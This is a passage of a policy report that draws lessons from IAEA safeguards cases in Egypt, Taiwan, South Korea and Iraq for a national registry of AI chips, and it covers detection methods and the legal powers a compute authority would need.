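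The IAEA found signs of Egypt's undeclared nuclear work in open publications. It had asked in 2001 about traces of nuclear material in hot cells, and Egypt had replied two years later that they came from contaminated reactor water. In 2004 the agency examined the publications, raised the matter with Egyptian officials in September and sent inspectors. Egypt cooperated, and its account agreed with what they found. ElBaradei reported no sign of a weapons programme.

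Al Arabiya's *IAEA finds high-enriched uranium traces in Egypt* reports that a presidential decree strengthened the Atomic Energy Authority's powers in 2006. The authority then searched the whole country and found more unreported material, including several items of depleted uranium. This supports the claim that it had previously lacked the powers it needed. A 2010 law established an independent regulator. In 2007 and 2008, environmental samples from the research site at Inshas contained particles of high enriched uranium. Egypt suggested that contaminated transport containers had brought them in. The IAEA had no evidence against this but had not identified the source, and it considered the older issues closed. When the press reported the particles in May 2009, a foreign ministry spokesman told AFP (2009) that the reports were "erroneous and old".

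### Taiwan

Taiwan's safeguards status is unusual because most governments do not recognise it as a state. When its government, the Republic of China, left the United Nations, it also lost its place in the IAEA. It has no comprehensive agreement based on INFCIRC/153. The IAEA inspects it under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States, published as *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972). This agreement covers only items on an inventory list, which includes plants, equipment and material supplied by the United States, and nuclear material that those items produce or process. Material from elsewhere did not have to be listed if it never came into contact with a listed item. A separate agreement, *The Text of a Safeguards Agreement* (1969), covered the Taiwan Research Reactor, which Canada had supplied. Neither agreement required Taiwan to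 declare everything nuclear on the island, so its records could comply with both and still omit a great deal.

The reactor belonged to the Institute for Nuclear Energy Research. In 1972, US intelligence analysts estimated that it could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year. They judged that Taiwan intended to develop the capability to make and test a nuclear device but would probably stop short of doing so. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) includes this estimate and other declassified American documents, which record Taiwan's repeated attempts to buy reprocessing technology from European firms. The institute also had a hot laboratory, where staff could have produced small quantities of plutonium. By 1978, American officials suspected that Chungshan, a military research institute, was secretly working on uranium enrichment.

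Taiwan volunteered little about its plutonium facilities, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* (1997). In March 1977 an official, probably an IAEA inspector, told the Americans about an unsafeguarded exit port in the reactor's fuel pond. Fuel removed through it could have escaped the agency's checks. Inspectors had found no diversion by then, and they blamed the gap more on Taiwan's lack of cooperation than on the safeguards.

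In early 1977 the US ambassador in Taiwan, Leonard Unger, wrote that the nuclear research institute there was helping to carry out an apparent government decision to acquire the capability to make a nuclear explosive. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo had promised him in September 1976 that Taiwan would give up reprocessing, but within four months the institute was in touch with a Dutch firm about the technology. When Unger protested, the vice foreign minister seemed bewildered, so some senior officials may really not have known. *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, describes two decades of weapons work under civilian cover. By its account, General Hau Pei-tsun ordered the nuclear institute in 1985 to reach a point from which it could produce weapons within three to six months.

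Some evidence suggests that Taiwan was not developing weapons, but it does not account for the work of the 1980s. American officials concluded in a briefing from about September 1978 that nothing then indicated a weapons development programme, although some projects needed close scrutiny. In 2004 Taiwan's Atomic Energy Council told the Taipei Times that its plutonium experiments had concerned fuel for power stations and had ended in the late 1970s, but Taiwan was secretly building a plutonium plant in the 1980s. It would be misleading to say that the national authority "missed" this programme, because the authority was part of a government whose military leaders wanted the hidden work done.

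IAEA inspections and American intelligence uncovered the activities of the 1970s. The United States sent teams of experts and made increasingly detailed demands. In April 1977 Chiang accepted a note that required Taiwan to suspend the reactor, give up its plutonium and bring all present and future nuclear facilities under its agreement with the United States. The institute closed its hot laboratory. Only a few of its officials knew why the reactor had stopped, and the others were given a cover story about routine maintenance. In September 1978, after American questions about Chungshan and laser enrichment, Chiang declared that his government had no intention whatsoever of developing nuclear weapons. The reactor was allowed to restart that year.

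Taiwan later began the secret plutonium plant. The United States learned about it from Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, the research institute's deputy director and a CIA informant, who left Taiwan in January 1988. American officials visited the site soon afterwards, and the United States insisted that Taiwan dismantle the plant and shut the reactor permanently. The United States could demand this because Taiwan depended on it for security and reactor fuel. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, Taiwan filled the plant with concrete, which took 50 trucks and most of the island's concrete production for a day. Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission still accepts IAEA inspections under the three-party agreement.

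### Ignorance, lack of authority, false entries and complicity

Most of the cases contain more than one kind of failure, and the evidence for each kind varies in quality.

| Failure | Clearest example | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | South Korea's ministry, which says it learned of the laser enrichment in June 2004 | The government's own account, which the IAEA reported without confirming |
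| Lack of authority | Egypt's Atomic Energy Authority | Its own admission, which the decree and search of 2006 support |
| False entries | South Korea's inventory listing of 1982 and discard report of 1983 | The IAEA compared them with the dates of the experiment, but who wrote them, and why, is not public |
| Complicity | Taiwan's weapons programme | American documents from the time and later research, against official denials |

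Romania is a case of complicity if FAS is right about Ceausescu, and a case of ignorance only for the government that succeeded him. That government's claim to have discovered the work is again self-reported, but it is easier to believe because nobody was forcing the government to speak.

In the three countries with comprehensive agreements, the IAEA is known to have found false entries for only one item, South Korea's fuel assembly. Most of the other material had never been reported. The decisive evidence came from dust particles, published papers, a change of government, inspectors' observations at a fuel pond, and a defector. No case came to light because an account failed to balance. This does not make the accounts useless, since they may well have deterred diversion or caught it early enough to avoid a scandal, and the experiments outside Taiwan involved very small amounts.

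### How the Board of Governors responded

Under the IAEA's statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds that the state has not complied, it calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports the finding to the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board did report Romania's case, which involved 100 milligrams of plutonium and which the government had disclosed without being asked.

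South Korea had separated plutonium and enriched uranium, denied to inspectors that it had done some of this, and refused them visits. On 26 November 2004 the Board agreed on a conclusion by its chair, Ingrid Hall of Canada, without adopting a resolution or making a finding of non-compliance (IAEA 2004). The Board shared ElBaradei's "serious concern" at the failure to report, but noted that the quantities were not significant and that nothing indicated the experiments had continued. It also welcomed South Korea's cooperation. The Board treated Egypt similarly the following year, although ElBaradei had called its failures only "a matter of concern". It had asked for the South Korean report to be made public, but did not do so for the Egyptian one.

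The IAEA Board of Governors was less lenient with Libya and Iran. In March 2004 it found Libya, which had admitted to a secret weapons programme, in non-compliance and had the case reported to the Security Council for information only. It found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Council in February 2006.

In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, Goldschmidt (2009) called the decisions on South Korea and Egypt "two unfortunate precedents". He argued that failing to declare nuclear material for a long period is non-compliance, however small the amount. Iran was already exploiting the inconsistency by claiming that its referral had no legal basis because the inspectors had never concluded there was "non-compliance". However, ElBaradei's report on Libya had not used the word either.

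Goldschmidt thought politics had influenced both decisions. South Korea was taking part in talks about North Korea's nuclear programme in 2004, so a referral would have been embarrassing. The Board had also not yet made a finding against Iran, whose violations were much more serious. In Egypt's case, the Board probably wanted to follow the South Korean precedent and avoid putting Egypt in the same category as Iran. Goldschmidt rejected the official reasons for leniency towards Egypt. If publishing an experiment excused a state from declaring it, any state could publish something about its secret work and later plead an oversight. Some of the experiments were decades old, but others had continued until 2003. The Board had not treated Iran's undeclared experiments as trivial, although Iran had used only 1.6 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride to test centrifuges at one site.

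The Board's position is defensible. Goldschmidt accepted that it need not make a formal finding if it thinks the circumstances do not warrant one, and he saw no sign of military involvement or a policy of concealment in either country. Ignoring such differences would mean treating a careless laboratory like a weapons programme. Goldschmidt argued that the Board could express these differences in the form of its report, as it had done with Libya. Libya suffered no penalty for being reported. The United States lifted sanctions, and by January 2008 Libya had a seat on the Security Council. However, Libya had given up an entire weapons programme, which brought rewards that South Korea could not expect for admitting to a few experiments. Romania is the better comparison, and it supports Goldschmidt's argument because the Board reported a smaller breach there and thanked the government in the same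 decision.

Goldschmidt proposed that the Board treat any special report on a country as a report of non-compliance unless it stated otherwise, and that it belatedly report South Korea and Egypt to the Security Council for information. One objection is that IAEA staff might then avoid special reports and mention breaches only in the less detailed annual report. Goldschmidt thought this risk very low, because the staff would not dare to cover up something that might prove serious. He was less confident a few months later, when he complained in his article on Egypt that the staff had not promptly told the Board about the additional material or the enriched particles, and that they seemed reluctant to report fully on the country.

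They had also omitted the Atomic Energy Authority's 2004 admission from the report that the Board considered when it discussed Egypt's failures in February 2005. The Authority, which was responsible for Egypt's declarations, had said it could not control everything it was supposed to declare. Goldschmidt recommended that the IAEA evaluate how effective and independent state systems are, starting with countries that had already broken their obligations.

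## When the reporting state may be the violator

A stronger national authority would hardly have exposed Taiwan's weapons programme, since the government itself wanted the work done. The difficulty can be put as a general argument against self-reporting:

1. The international verifier relies on what a state declares.
2. A state that violates its agreement controls what it declares.
3. Therefore, accounting cannot detect a violation that the state wants to hide.

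If the argument is sound, a compute registry could reassure only the government that keeps it. Both premises are true within limits, and those limits determine how useful a registry is.

### How far the premises hold

The first premise accurately describes the paperwork. According to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), states sent the agency about 700,000 accounting entries a year, while tips from other governments and outsiders were a very small part of its information. But inspectors check these entries and take their own measurements. They depend on the state mainly for the list of places to visit.

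In *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards*, Cooley and Moran think the IAEA must assume that a national authority would be complicit in any diversion by the state, because the authority is usually part of the government. According to them, the agency had not yet worked out how to save effort by using a national authority's records without weakening its own checks. This may be why national inspections have replaced so few of the IAEA's.

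However, a government controls only its own report of an international transfer. When nuclear material crosses a border, the exporting state reports a shipment, the importing state reports a receipt, and the IAEA pairs the two reports in a process called transit matching. To hide an import, a state therefore needs the exporter to stay silent as well. *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching*, a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, puts the volume at about 900,000 reported transactions a year, of which some 500,000 are domestic or foreign transfers. The IAEA checks joint research in a similar way. If one state declares a joint project under the Additional Protocol, analysts look for it in the partner's declaration. Matching is much weaker inside a country, where one government can arrange both reports.

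A state that falsifies its reports also has to keep them consistent with each other over years and across many officials, which is harder than telling a single lie. But this helps expose violations only if someone compares the reports, as South Korea's contradictory entries for its fuel assembly show.

A declaration is still useful even if the state writes every word of it, because it is a claim that somebody can disprove, which is much harder to do with silence. Some plants strengthen this effect with "mailbox" declarations, in which the operator enters its figures into a system that timestamps them and afterwards can neither retrieve nor alter them. The IAEA can combine this with random or unannounced visits, so that the operator must commit to its figures before it knows whether anyone will check. If a plant enters false figures on 20 of its 250 working days and inspectors arrive on 10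 days chosen at random, the chance that they come on at least one of the false days is a little under 60 percent, a risk that a cautious government might not accept.

These replies show that accounts can expose a false declaration, but not that they can prove a declaration honest. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that inspectors might demonstrate a violation unambiguously but can never definitively establish compliance. It also considered the search for undeclared plants probably more important than small improvements at declared ones, though poor safeguards at declared plants would make diversion more attractive. Good accounts thus push a determined state towards the slower and more expensive route of building a separate, secret supply of material, as Iraq did.

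### Correct accounts in Iraq

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre twice a year. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, writes that the declared areas were mainly two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, and covered little more than a quarter of the site. The minister Douglas Hogg told the British Parliament that the IAEA's reports had not indicated any significant diversion of safeguarded material, although Iraq had circumvented safeguards (Hansard, 1991).

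In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare all its weapons-usable nuclear material and gave the IAEA exceptional powers to inspect. Iraq first replied that it had none, although its own safeguards accounts included highly enriched fuel for its reactors. Nine days later it submitted a second declaration. According to Thorne's chronology, Iraq then admitted for the first time to some material and facilities unknown to the IAEA, but FAS describes the inventory as limited to material already declared under safeguards.

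The first inspection team arrived in May and soon located most of the safeguarded material. Iraqi staff had moved the irradiated high enriched fuel during the bombing and buried it in pits on farmland, but they readily showed inspectors where it was. Elsewhere at Tuwaitha, somebody had wrecked buildings further after the air raids, scattered debris to cover traces of earlier work and burned records. Iraq said that another site, Tarmiya, made electrical transformers. The inspectors noticed that the site had required a huge electrical load and contained many identical distribution cabinets, which did not fit this explanation.

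Soon after the team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. Veterans of the American wartime bomb project studied the inspectors' pictures of Tarmiya and helped identify an electromagnetic enrichment programme. The discs were the powerful magnets this process uses to separate a beam of uranium by mass. Iraq kept the second team out of a military camp for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. When guards stopped the team at another camp, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Their colleagues chased it and photographed nearly a hundred loaded vehicles. The IAEA team concluded that Iraq had an undeclared enrichment programme.

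On 7 July Iraq acknowledged three methods of enrichment and nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. Some of the uranium had come from Brazil, Niger and Portugal, and Iraq had produced the rest from its own ores as a by-product of making phosphate fertiliser. Transit matching can expose an unreported import if the seller files a report, but there is no seller to report uranium that a country produces itself.

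Iraq is strong evidence against relying on self-reporting. Its declared accounts were broadly correct, yet it ran a hidden nuclear programme alongside them for about a decade. The case also shows why it is useful to make a state put its claims on record, since inspectors could check Iraq's claim about transformers against the wiring. But they could do this only after Iraq had lost a war, and they needed intelligence from other governments and inspection powers that no ordinary safeguards agreement provides.

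In *Timeline IRAQ*, Baute (2004), who headed the IAEA's Iraq office, blames the failure on a shared assumption that treaty members would keep their promises, so the agency only had to verify what they declared. He argues that the access later granted by the Additional Protocol would have let inspectors prevent most of the secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. That seems right for Tuwaitha, although Iraq might have responded by moving more of the work elsewhere.

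The IAEA began to change its methods in 1991, when it set up a unit for open-source information. It told its Board that it would use both public information and intelligence supplied by member states. In 1993 it opened a voluntary scheme for reporting exports and imports that existing agreements did not cover, including some equipment. It wrote its first evaluation of a state as a whole in 1995, two years before the Board approved the model Additional Protocol.

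### Evaluating a state as a whole

To evaluate a state, the IAEA combines the state's reports, findings from the agency's own inspections and analysis, and information from open sources or third parties. Staff first check each item for accuracy and credibility. They then check whether all the information is consistent with the nuclear programme the state has declared.

Some of the comparisons are mundane. For example, analysts check a state's reported stock of depleted uranium against a directory of radiotherapy centres, because some radiotherapy machines contain it as shielding. If the directory lists a hospital with such a machine and the state has reported no depleted uranium, the IAEA follows up. It may send a letter, inspect, or use its wider access under the Additional Protocol, but it always approaches the state first, since the explanation may be a mislabelled sample or a clerical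 mistake.

State reports still make up most of the information the IAEA evaluates. In 2025 the agency collected nearly 1,000 samples and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua. Even a single sample can contradict years of reports, as one did in South Korea. The IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation* says analysts routinely use satellite images to check states' statements and plan visits.

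Images can show activity at a site without showing its purpose. In February 2026 the IAEA (2026) told Iran that it had seen, in images, regular vehicle movements at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium. Iran maintained that military attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable and impracticable. PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* describes similar sightings at the Natanz and Fordow enrichment sites. The agency could not enter any of the three sites to find out what the activity was.

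Outside information can also point to a violation that does not exist. After inspectors left Iraq in 1998, foreign governments relied on defectors, satellite pictures and records of attempted purchases. Baute notes that defectors can embellish or invent stories that nobody can verify, and that even detailed procurement data did not show what was happening in Iraq. Inspectors returned in late 2002. In March 2003 ElBaradei told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme, and later searches supported this finding.

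This is one reason some governments distrust the whole approach. *Lexical History of the State level Concept* (2020), from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, describes a "toxic" debate that included challenges to the IAEA's objectivity. A state may reasonably worry that a rival's intelligence service is supplying information to the agency. The IAEA responded by using the same six technical factors for every state, such as its fuel cycle and the capabilities of its state system, and by promising not to act on any information without thorough analysis. It conceded that it had found some third-party information not credible.

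The IAEA offers "credible" assurance and says that absolute assurance is impossible. Even credible assurance takes time. According to the European Union, 63 states with an Additional Protocol were still waiting in 2026 for the agency's conclusion on undeclared material. Cooley and Moran attribute some of the missing conclusions to poor cooperation, which may be due to a lack of staff or legal authority as well as unwillingness.

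### Evidence about undeclared chips

A government that keeps a compute registry may be counting its own chips. It might train models for its armed forces, or depend on a company whose data centers it is supposed to inspect. It might also want to protect a national champion from foreign restrictions. Any of these would give it a reason to leave something out of the registry, so other governments would want evidence outside its control.

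In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement of an AI agreement into tracking new chips, finding undeclared existing chips, and preventing misuse of monitored chips. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as the number of chips needed for a violation falls. They analyze only technical feasibility, not legal and commercial obstacles, which could limit enforcement sooner.

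The closest equivalent to an exporter's report is a chip maker's record of sales. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that even a classified government project probably obtained its chips through traceable channels at some point. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming owners, and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown holders. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million untraced, still enough for ten sites of 100,000 chips each.

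Knowing who owns a chip does not establish where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centers, which covers only large and visible ones, accounts for 15 percent of the chips. Sales records also miss later resale unless the new owner reports it, and they are independent evidence only if the violator does not control the seller. Few governments could alter TSMC's books, but a government with its own chip industry could falsify production and sales records together, which would put it in the same position as Iraq with the uranium it produced domestically.

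Satellite images can reveal a large data center without the host state's permission. Analysts recognize the building mostly by its cooling equipment, which looks more ordinary at smaller sites. The table uses estimates from Koopmanschap and Barten, who count chips in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia data center GPU.

| Size in H100 equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling visible from outside | How many data centers are at least this large |
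|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large chiller plants or tall cooling towers, unusual for so small a building | 335 to 1,325 worldwide |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, also common at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units beside a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

One test of automatic image recognition found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Four sites is a very small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold of 10,000 chips rests on this single analysis. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the threshold assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide.

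Electricity use offers a partly independent check. A data center draws a high, steady load, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Scher and colleagues compare the consumption of several hundred thousand chips to that of a small city and note that satellites can see the transmission lines that supply such loads. They also expect governments to share electricity data more readily than other intelligence. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories have equally steady loads, so an inspector would have to visit to tell them apart from data centers. Where the state owns the utility, the meter readings are also self-reported.

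A state could power a data center without using the grid. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which is within the output range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers. They also cite a trend of chips delivering about 1.6 times as much performance per watt each year. If that continues, chips five years newer could supply the same computing capacity with about 12 megawatts (130/1.6⁵). A site with this capacity, which satellites can easily find today, would then be close to the limit of detection.

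People who work at a hidden site can reveal things that meters and satellites can't, including what the chips are for. One such person exposed Taiwan's secret plutonium plant. But the absence of a whistleblower is weak evidence that a state is complying, because a small and loyal staff may keep a secret, and in some countries an informant risks prison or worse. Allegations can also be false, so they are most useful when they lead inspectors to a place they can enter.

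### Combining the evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification, which would be largely independent of each other, for rules on projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. It separates the task of verifying that declared computing was what its owner said it was from the task of verifying that there was no undeclared computing, in either known or hidden data centers.

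Three of the layers are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure physical signs such as power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A violator who defeats one layer should still face the rest. For example, a company that tampers with a power sensor might still need every engineer to give the same false account in separate interviews.

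Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every implementation problem they identified, but they warn that a violator could probably get around the technical layers until much more research is complete. The layers that rely on people could start sooner, but their effectiveness is uncertain because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how well they lie. Other countries may also be unable to check intelligence. The scheme uses satellite images and open sources only as supplements because they are less robust. That ranking seems fair for proving what a chip has done, but an image may still be the first clue to an undeclared building, since sensors only monitor the chips they are attached to.

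*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) starts from the IAEA's methods instead. It lists 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate states and looks for an equivalent of each for AI models and for compute. It then judges how feasible each equivalent would be, based on technical difficulty, the need for international cooperation, political interest and the time required. It discusses three of the tools in detail.

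Krawec rates a database of open-source information as highly feasible. The IAEA's system searches the web for news, scientific papers, company announcements and other material, and adds new items twice a day. Software tags each item by country and facility and predicts its relevance, then an analyst responsible for that country confirms or discards it. Independent researchers could build a similar database for AI, using patent filings and hardware shipping data, without permission from any government or developer. Krawec gives voluntary reporting by AI developers a medium rating because it depends on their willingness. She rates itemised hardware inventories low because she thinks they need a central international body with the power to demand them.

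These are one researcher's judgments, and the low rating applies to an international inventory. A national government could by law require data centers on its territory to provide the same list, without waiting for a new agency. Krawec's ranking also reverses the history of nuclear safeguards, in which inventories came two decades before the open-source unit. Starting with open sources is sensible if nothing else is available, but much of the IAEA's method is comparing outside information with a declaration. A photograph of a new data center can reveal an omission only if there is a register to check it against. Krawec recommends combining open sources and voluntary disclosures with third-party measurements or inspections, for the same reason as the IAEA.

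### What accounting alone cannot detect

Chips that a government leaves out of its first declaration would not cause a discrepancy in any later balance, just as Egypt's unreported uranium did not. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if all new chips are tracked from the factory, the search for hidden chips can be limited to those that existed when the agreement began. This hidden stock would lose some of its value as chips failed and newer ones outperformed them, whereas plutonium does not lose its value on any useful timescale. But better training methods would let the owner do more with the chips that still worked.

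Accounts cannot expose a transfer that both parties have agreed to hide, but world production figures can limit how many chips could be missing. If chip makers' totals are honest, registered chips are at their recorded locations, and registries can locate all but a million chips, no secret cluster can contain more than a million. That limit is far too loose for a verifier worried about clusters of 10,000.

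Finally, a state could violate an agreement by using chips it had declared for a prohibited training run. Unreported work in a declared reactor can leave particles that inspectors can find years later, but after a training run, the developer can copy the model to another country and delete the original.

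## Independence and legal authority of the national body

The Egyptian Atomic Energy Authority did not have power over all the nuclear material in Egypt, which Goldschmidt said explained poor control but did not excuse it. Experts usually recommend independence for such a body, but independence alone would not have given the Authority's staff access to anyone's storeroom. Advice about national authorities often conflates independence from operators, independence from the ministry that promotes the technology, and legal authority over everyone who holds the material.

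### Operators, promoters and holders

An authority is independent of operators if the people who check the accounts do not also run the plants. The IAEA recommends that a reactor's operator not serve as the national authority, because its staff would then audit their own work. An authority is independent of the ministry that promotes the industry if its head does not answer to a minister whose success depends on the industry's growth. Such a minister may not want to hear about a breach that could threaten an export contract. An authority has legal power over every holder if the law requires anyone in the country who has nuclear material to report it, and lets the authority compel them to.

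A national body can be separate from the operators and still answer to a ministry that sponsors their industry. The IAEA describes an unnamed country whose authority was part of the Ministry of Trade and Energy. The government moved the authority to the Ministry of Environment because of the first ministry's connection with the nuclear industry.

The US Energy Information Administration is independent, but it had to abandon a mandatory survey after a legal challenge. The agency collects statistics and runs no power stations. Although it is part of the Department of Energy, it can publish without any other official's approval. In early 2024 it ordered cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use, under an emergency procedure that postponed public consultation. A mining company and an industry association sued, and a judge temporarily halted the survey. The agency then dropped it and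 agreed to destroy the answers it had received. A compute registry that began with a hasty order could also be challenged in court and abandoned.

### Repairs in Egypt and South Korea

Egypt's Atomic Energy Authority had all three defects in 2004. It carried out nuclear research itself, so it was accounting for its own material. The preamble to the Egyptian government's *Egypt Executive regulation law 7 2010* (2023) cites a 1977 decree that placed the authority under the minister of electricity and energy. According to an IAEA country profile (2009), the same ministry oversaw the Nuclear Power Plants Authority, so one minister was responsible both for building reactors and for reporting on nuclear material. The Atomic Energy Authority also admitted that it could not reach every holder of nuclear material.

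The presidential decree of 2006 gave the authority legal power but not independence. The authority stayed under the same ministry and kept its laboratories, but its nationwide search found nuclear material that nobody had reported. It seems that a body with legal power can uncover such material even when it is not independent. The evidence is limited, because the IAEA had been asking Egypt questions since 2004 and the search might have happened without the decree. Goldschmidt also complained that the IAEA had not disclosed how much material the authority found, or where. Searching other people's storerooms is also an easier test for such a body than reporting honestly on its own.

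Egypt later created an independent regulator. Parliament passed Law 7 in March 2010, and the government set up the Egyptian Nuclear and Radiological Regulatory Authority on 5 March 2012. Egypt's report to the 2016 Nuclear Security Summit describes the authority as a separate legal person that has its own budget, reports to the Prime Minister and is responsible for safeguards as well as safety and security. The *Note verbale dated 22 April 2016 from the Permanent Mission of Egypt* (2016), a UN Security Council document, summarises the law. Article 25 forbids any nuclear or radiological activity without the regulator's licence, and articles 96 to 109 set penalties.

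These are the government's own descriptions of its law, and they do not show how strictly the regulator applies it. The regulator also draws people from the bodies it inspects. Zawya's *Egypt Madbouly appoints Hany Khodr as ENRRA chairman* (2025) reports that the Prime Minister chose a chairman who had been an accounting inspector at the Atomic Energy Authority from 2006 to 2012. A new regulator needs experienced staff, and in a small field they will often have worked for the bodies they now inspect.

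The Korea Institute of Nuclear Nonproliferation and Control (KINAC), a specialist agency, dates South Korea's state system to 1997, 22 years after the country's safeguards agreement. By that dating, the plutonium experiment of 1982 took place before the state system existed, but the laser enrichment of 2000 did not. The government founded KINAC in 2006, after the disclosures of 2004, to provide technical support for controls on nuclear material.

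According to South Korea's Nuclear Safety and Security Commission, a single ministry handled both nuclear promotion and regulation until the government created the commission in 2011 to make regulation more independent and fair. The commission first reported to the President and has been under the Prime Minister's Office since 2013. Two of its nine members are full-time, and the government and the National Assembly recommend the other seven. The law bars people involved in nuclear power projects from membership, according to Asia Business Daily's *Securing the Independence of the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission*.

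In 2008, three years before this separation, the IAEA concluded that all of South Korea's nuclear material was in peaceful use. Evidently it did not require an independent regulator in order to trust the accounts.

| Body | Independent of operators | Independent of the promoting ministry | Authority over every holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt's Atomic Energy Authority, 2004 | No | No | No, by its own admission |
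| The same body after the 2006 decree | No | No | Much stronger |
| Egypt's regulator since 2012 | Yes, in law | Yes, in law | Yes, through licences |
| South Korea's science ministry before 2011 | Formally, but it seems to have relied on KAERI's word | No, it was the promoter | No sign that it lacked the power |
| South Korea's commission since 2011 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Goldschmidt's proposal

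In *Concrete Steps to Improve the Nonproliferation Regime*, Goldschmidt (2009) proposed that the IAEA's Board of Governors request evaluations of how effective and independent state systems are, starting with past violators. The IAEA already assesses these systems when it decides how much to inspect, but under his proposal the Board would receive the assessments, which it did not in Egypt's case. He had also observed that states often cooperate more after the annual safeguards report names them as not fully cooperating.

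Outside reviews of regulators are an established practice in nuclear safety. Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA assesses Korea's nuclear safety regulations* describes a team, led by an American regulator, that interviewed South Korean officials and watched national inspectors at work. The team praised the country's progress towards an independent regulator. States invite such teams, but Goldschmidt's evaluations would not have required an invitation.

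Governments could object that the safeguards agreement requires them to maintain a system of accounting but does not specify which minister supervises it. The IAEA describes its advice on independence as non-mandatory. A poor grade might also bring more inspections, give a rival something to use against the state, or deter a reactor vendor. Egypt was upset when a one-page account of its case leaked in 2009, and Goldschmidt expected states that agreed with him to keep quiet at the Board.

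South Korea and Egypt could also have disputed their places on his starting list, because the Board had never formally found either in non-compliance. Evaluating every state in rotation would remove that objection, though it would take longer to reach the doubtful cases. A harder problem is that an organisation chart is easy to grade but only a rough guide to how the authority performs. A reviewer would learn more from checking whether the authority had ever entered a site against the holder's wishes or punished a state-owned operator.

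### Powers for a compute authority

A compute authority would need a law requiring all chip holders to register. If the duty fell only on data center operators, it would miss chips in a reseller's warehouse, a university basement or the estate of a bankrupt company. Egypt's law requires a licence for every nuclear activity, but compulsory registration would probably be enough for chips, most of which do ordinary commercial work. The IAEA points out that safeguards rules must also bind firms that hold no nuclear material, such as equipment makers. The equivalents for compute are chip sellers, brokers and landlords, whose records can reveal an unregistered buyer. The statute should create the duty to register but leave the minimum number of chips that triggers it to a regulation, which is easier to amend.

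The authority would also need power to enter premises and demand records. South Korea could turn the IAEA away from its laser centre because the visits were voluntary, and a national inspector without legal power to enter could be refused in the same way. The power must extend to places that are not on the register, since a search limited to registered sites would find only registered chips. Requiring a court warrant for unregistered premises would be a reasonable safeguard against abuse, provided a judge could grant it quickly on evidence such as an electricity bill. Holders should have to keep records of sales and disposals for several years, because a chip that is no longer in a holder's inventory is hard to trace by any other means.

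Penalties have to be large enough to make hiding chips a bad bet. A company that cares only about money will register if

p × F > G,

where p is the probability that the authority catches it, F is the fine and G is the gain from staying off the register. If hiding a cluster is worth $20 million and the chance of detection is 10 percent, the fine must exceed $200 million. Few legislatures will set fines that high for a paperwork offence, so power to confiscate or disconnect unregistered chips may deter more. Severe penalties can also discourage a holder from admitting an old omission, which is a reason to offer leniency for prompt disclosure. In South Korea, workers in the nuclear industry can report wrongdoing anonymously to an ombudsman, who can pay them compensation.

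Fines work poorly on the state's own bodies, because the money moves from one public account to another. For a ministry or a state-owned company, the law could make a named official personally responsible for the declaration and require the authority to report refusals to parliament.

Companies will resist if they think the registry will leak their secrets. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, ask who the verifiers would be, how they would secure what they collect, and whether collecting it would violate privacy or proprietary rights. They propose that monitoring built into chips record only a few critical facts, such as whether a training run has passed a compute threshold, and never the training data. A registry of owners, locations and quantities needs less information than that. Even so, a complete list of a country's large data centers would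 be valuable to competitors, thieves and foreign armies. The statute should make it a crime for staff to disclose entries, and should specify which other agencies may see them and for what purpose.

The last of these limits matters because a company that expects the police to use the registry for unrelated investigations has a reason to keep its entries vague. Such an expectation could come from cases like Apple's in 2016, which Bernabei and colleagues recall. The FBI demanded Apple's help to unlock a suspected terrorist's iPhone. Apple fought the demand, and the FBI hired a private firm to break into the phone before a court could decide.

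### Existing bodies that might do the job

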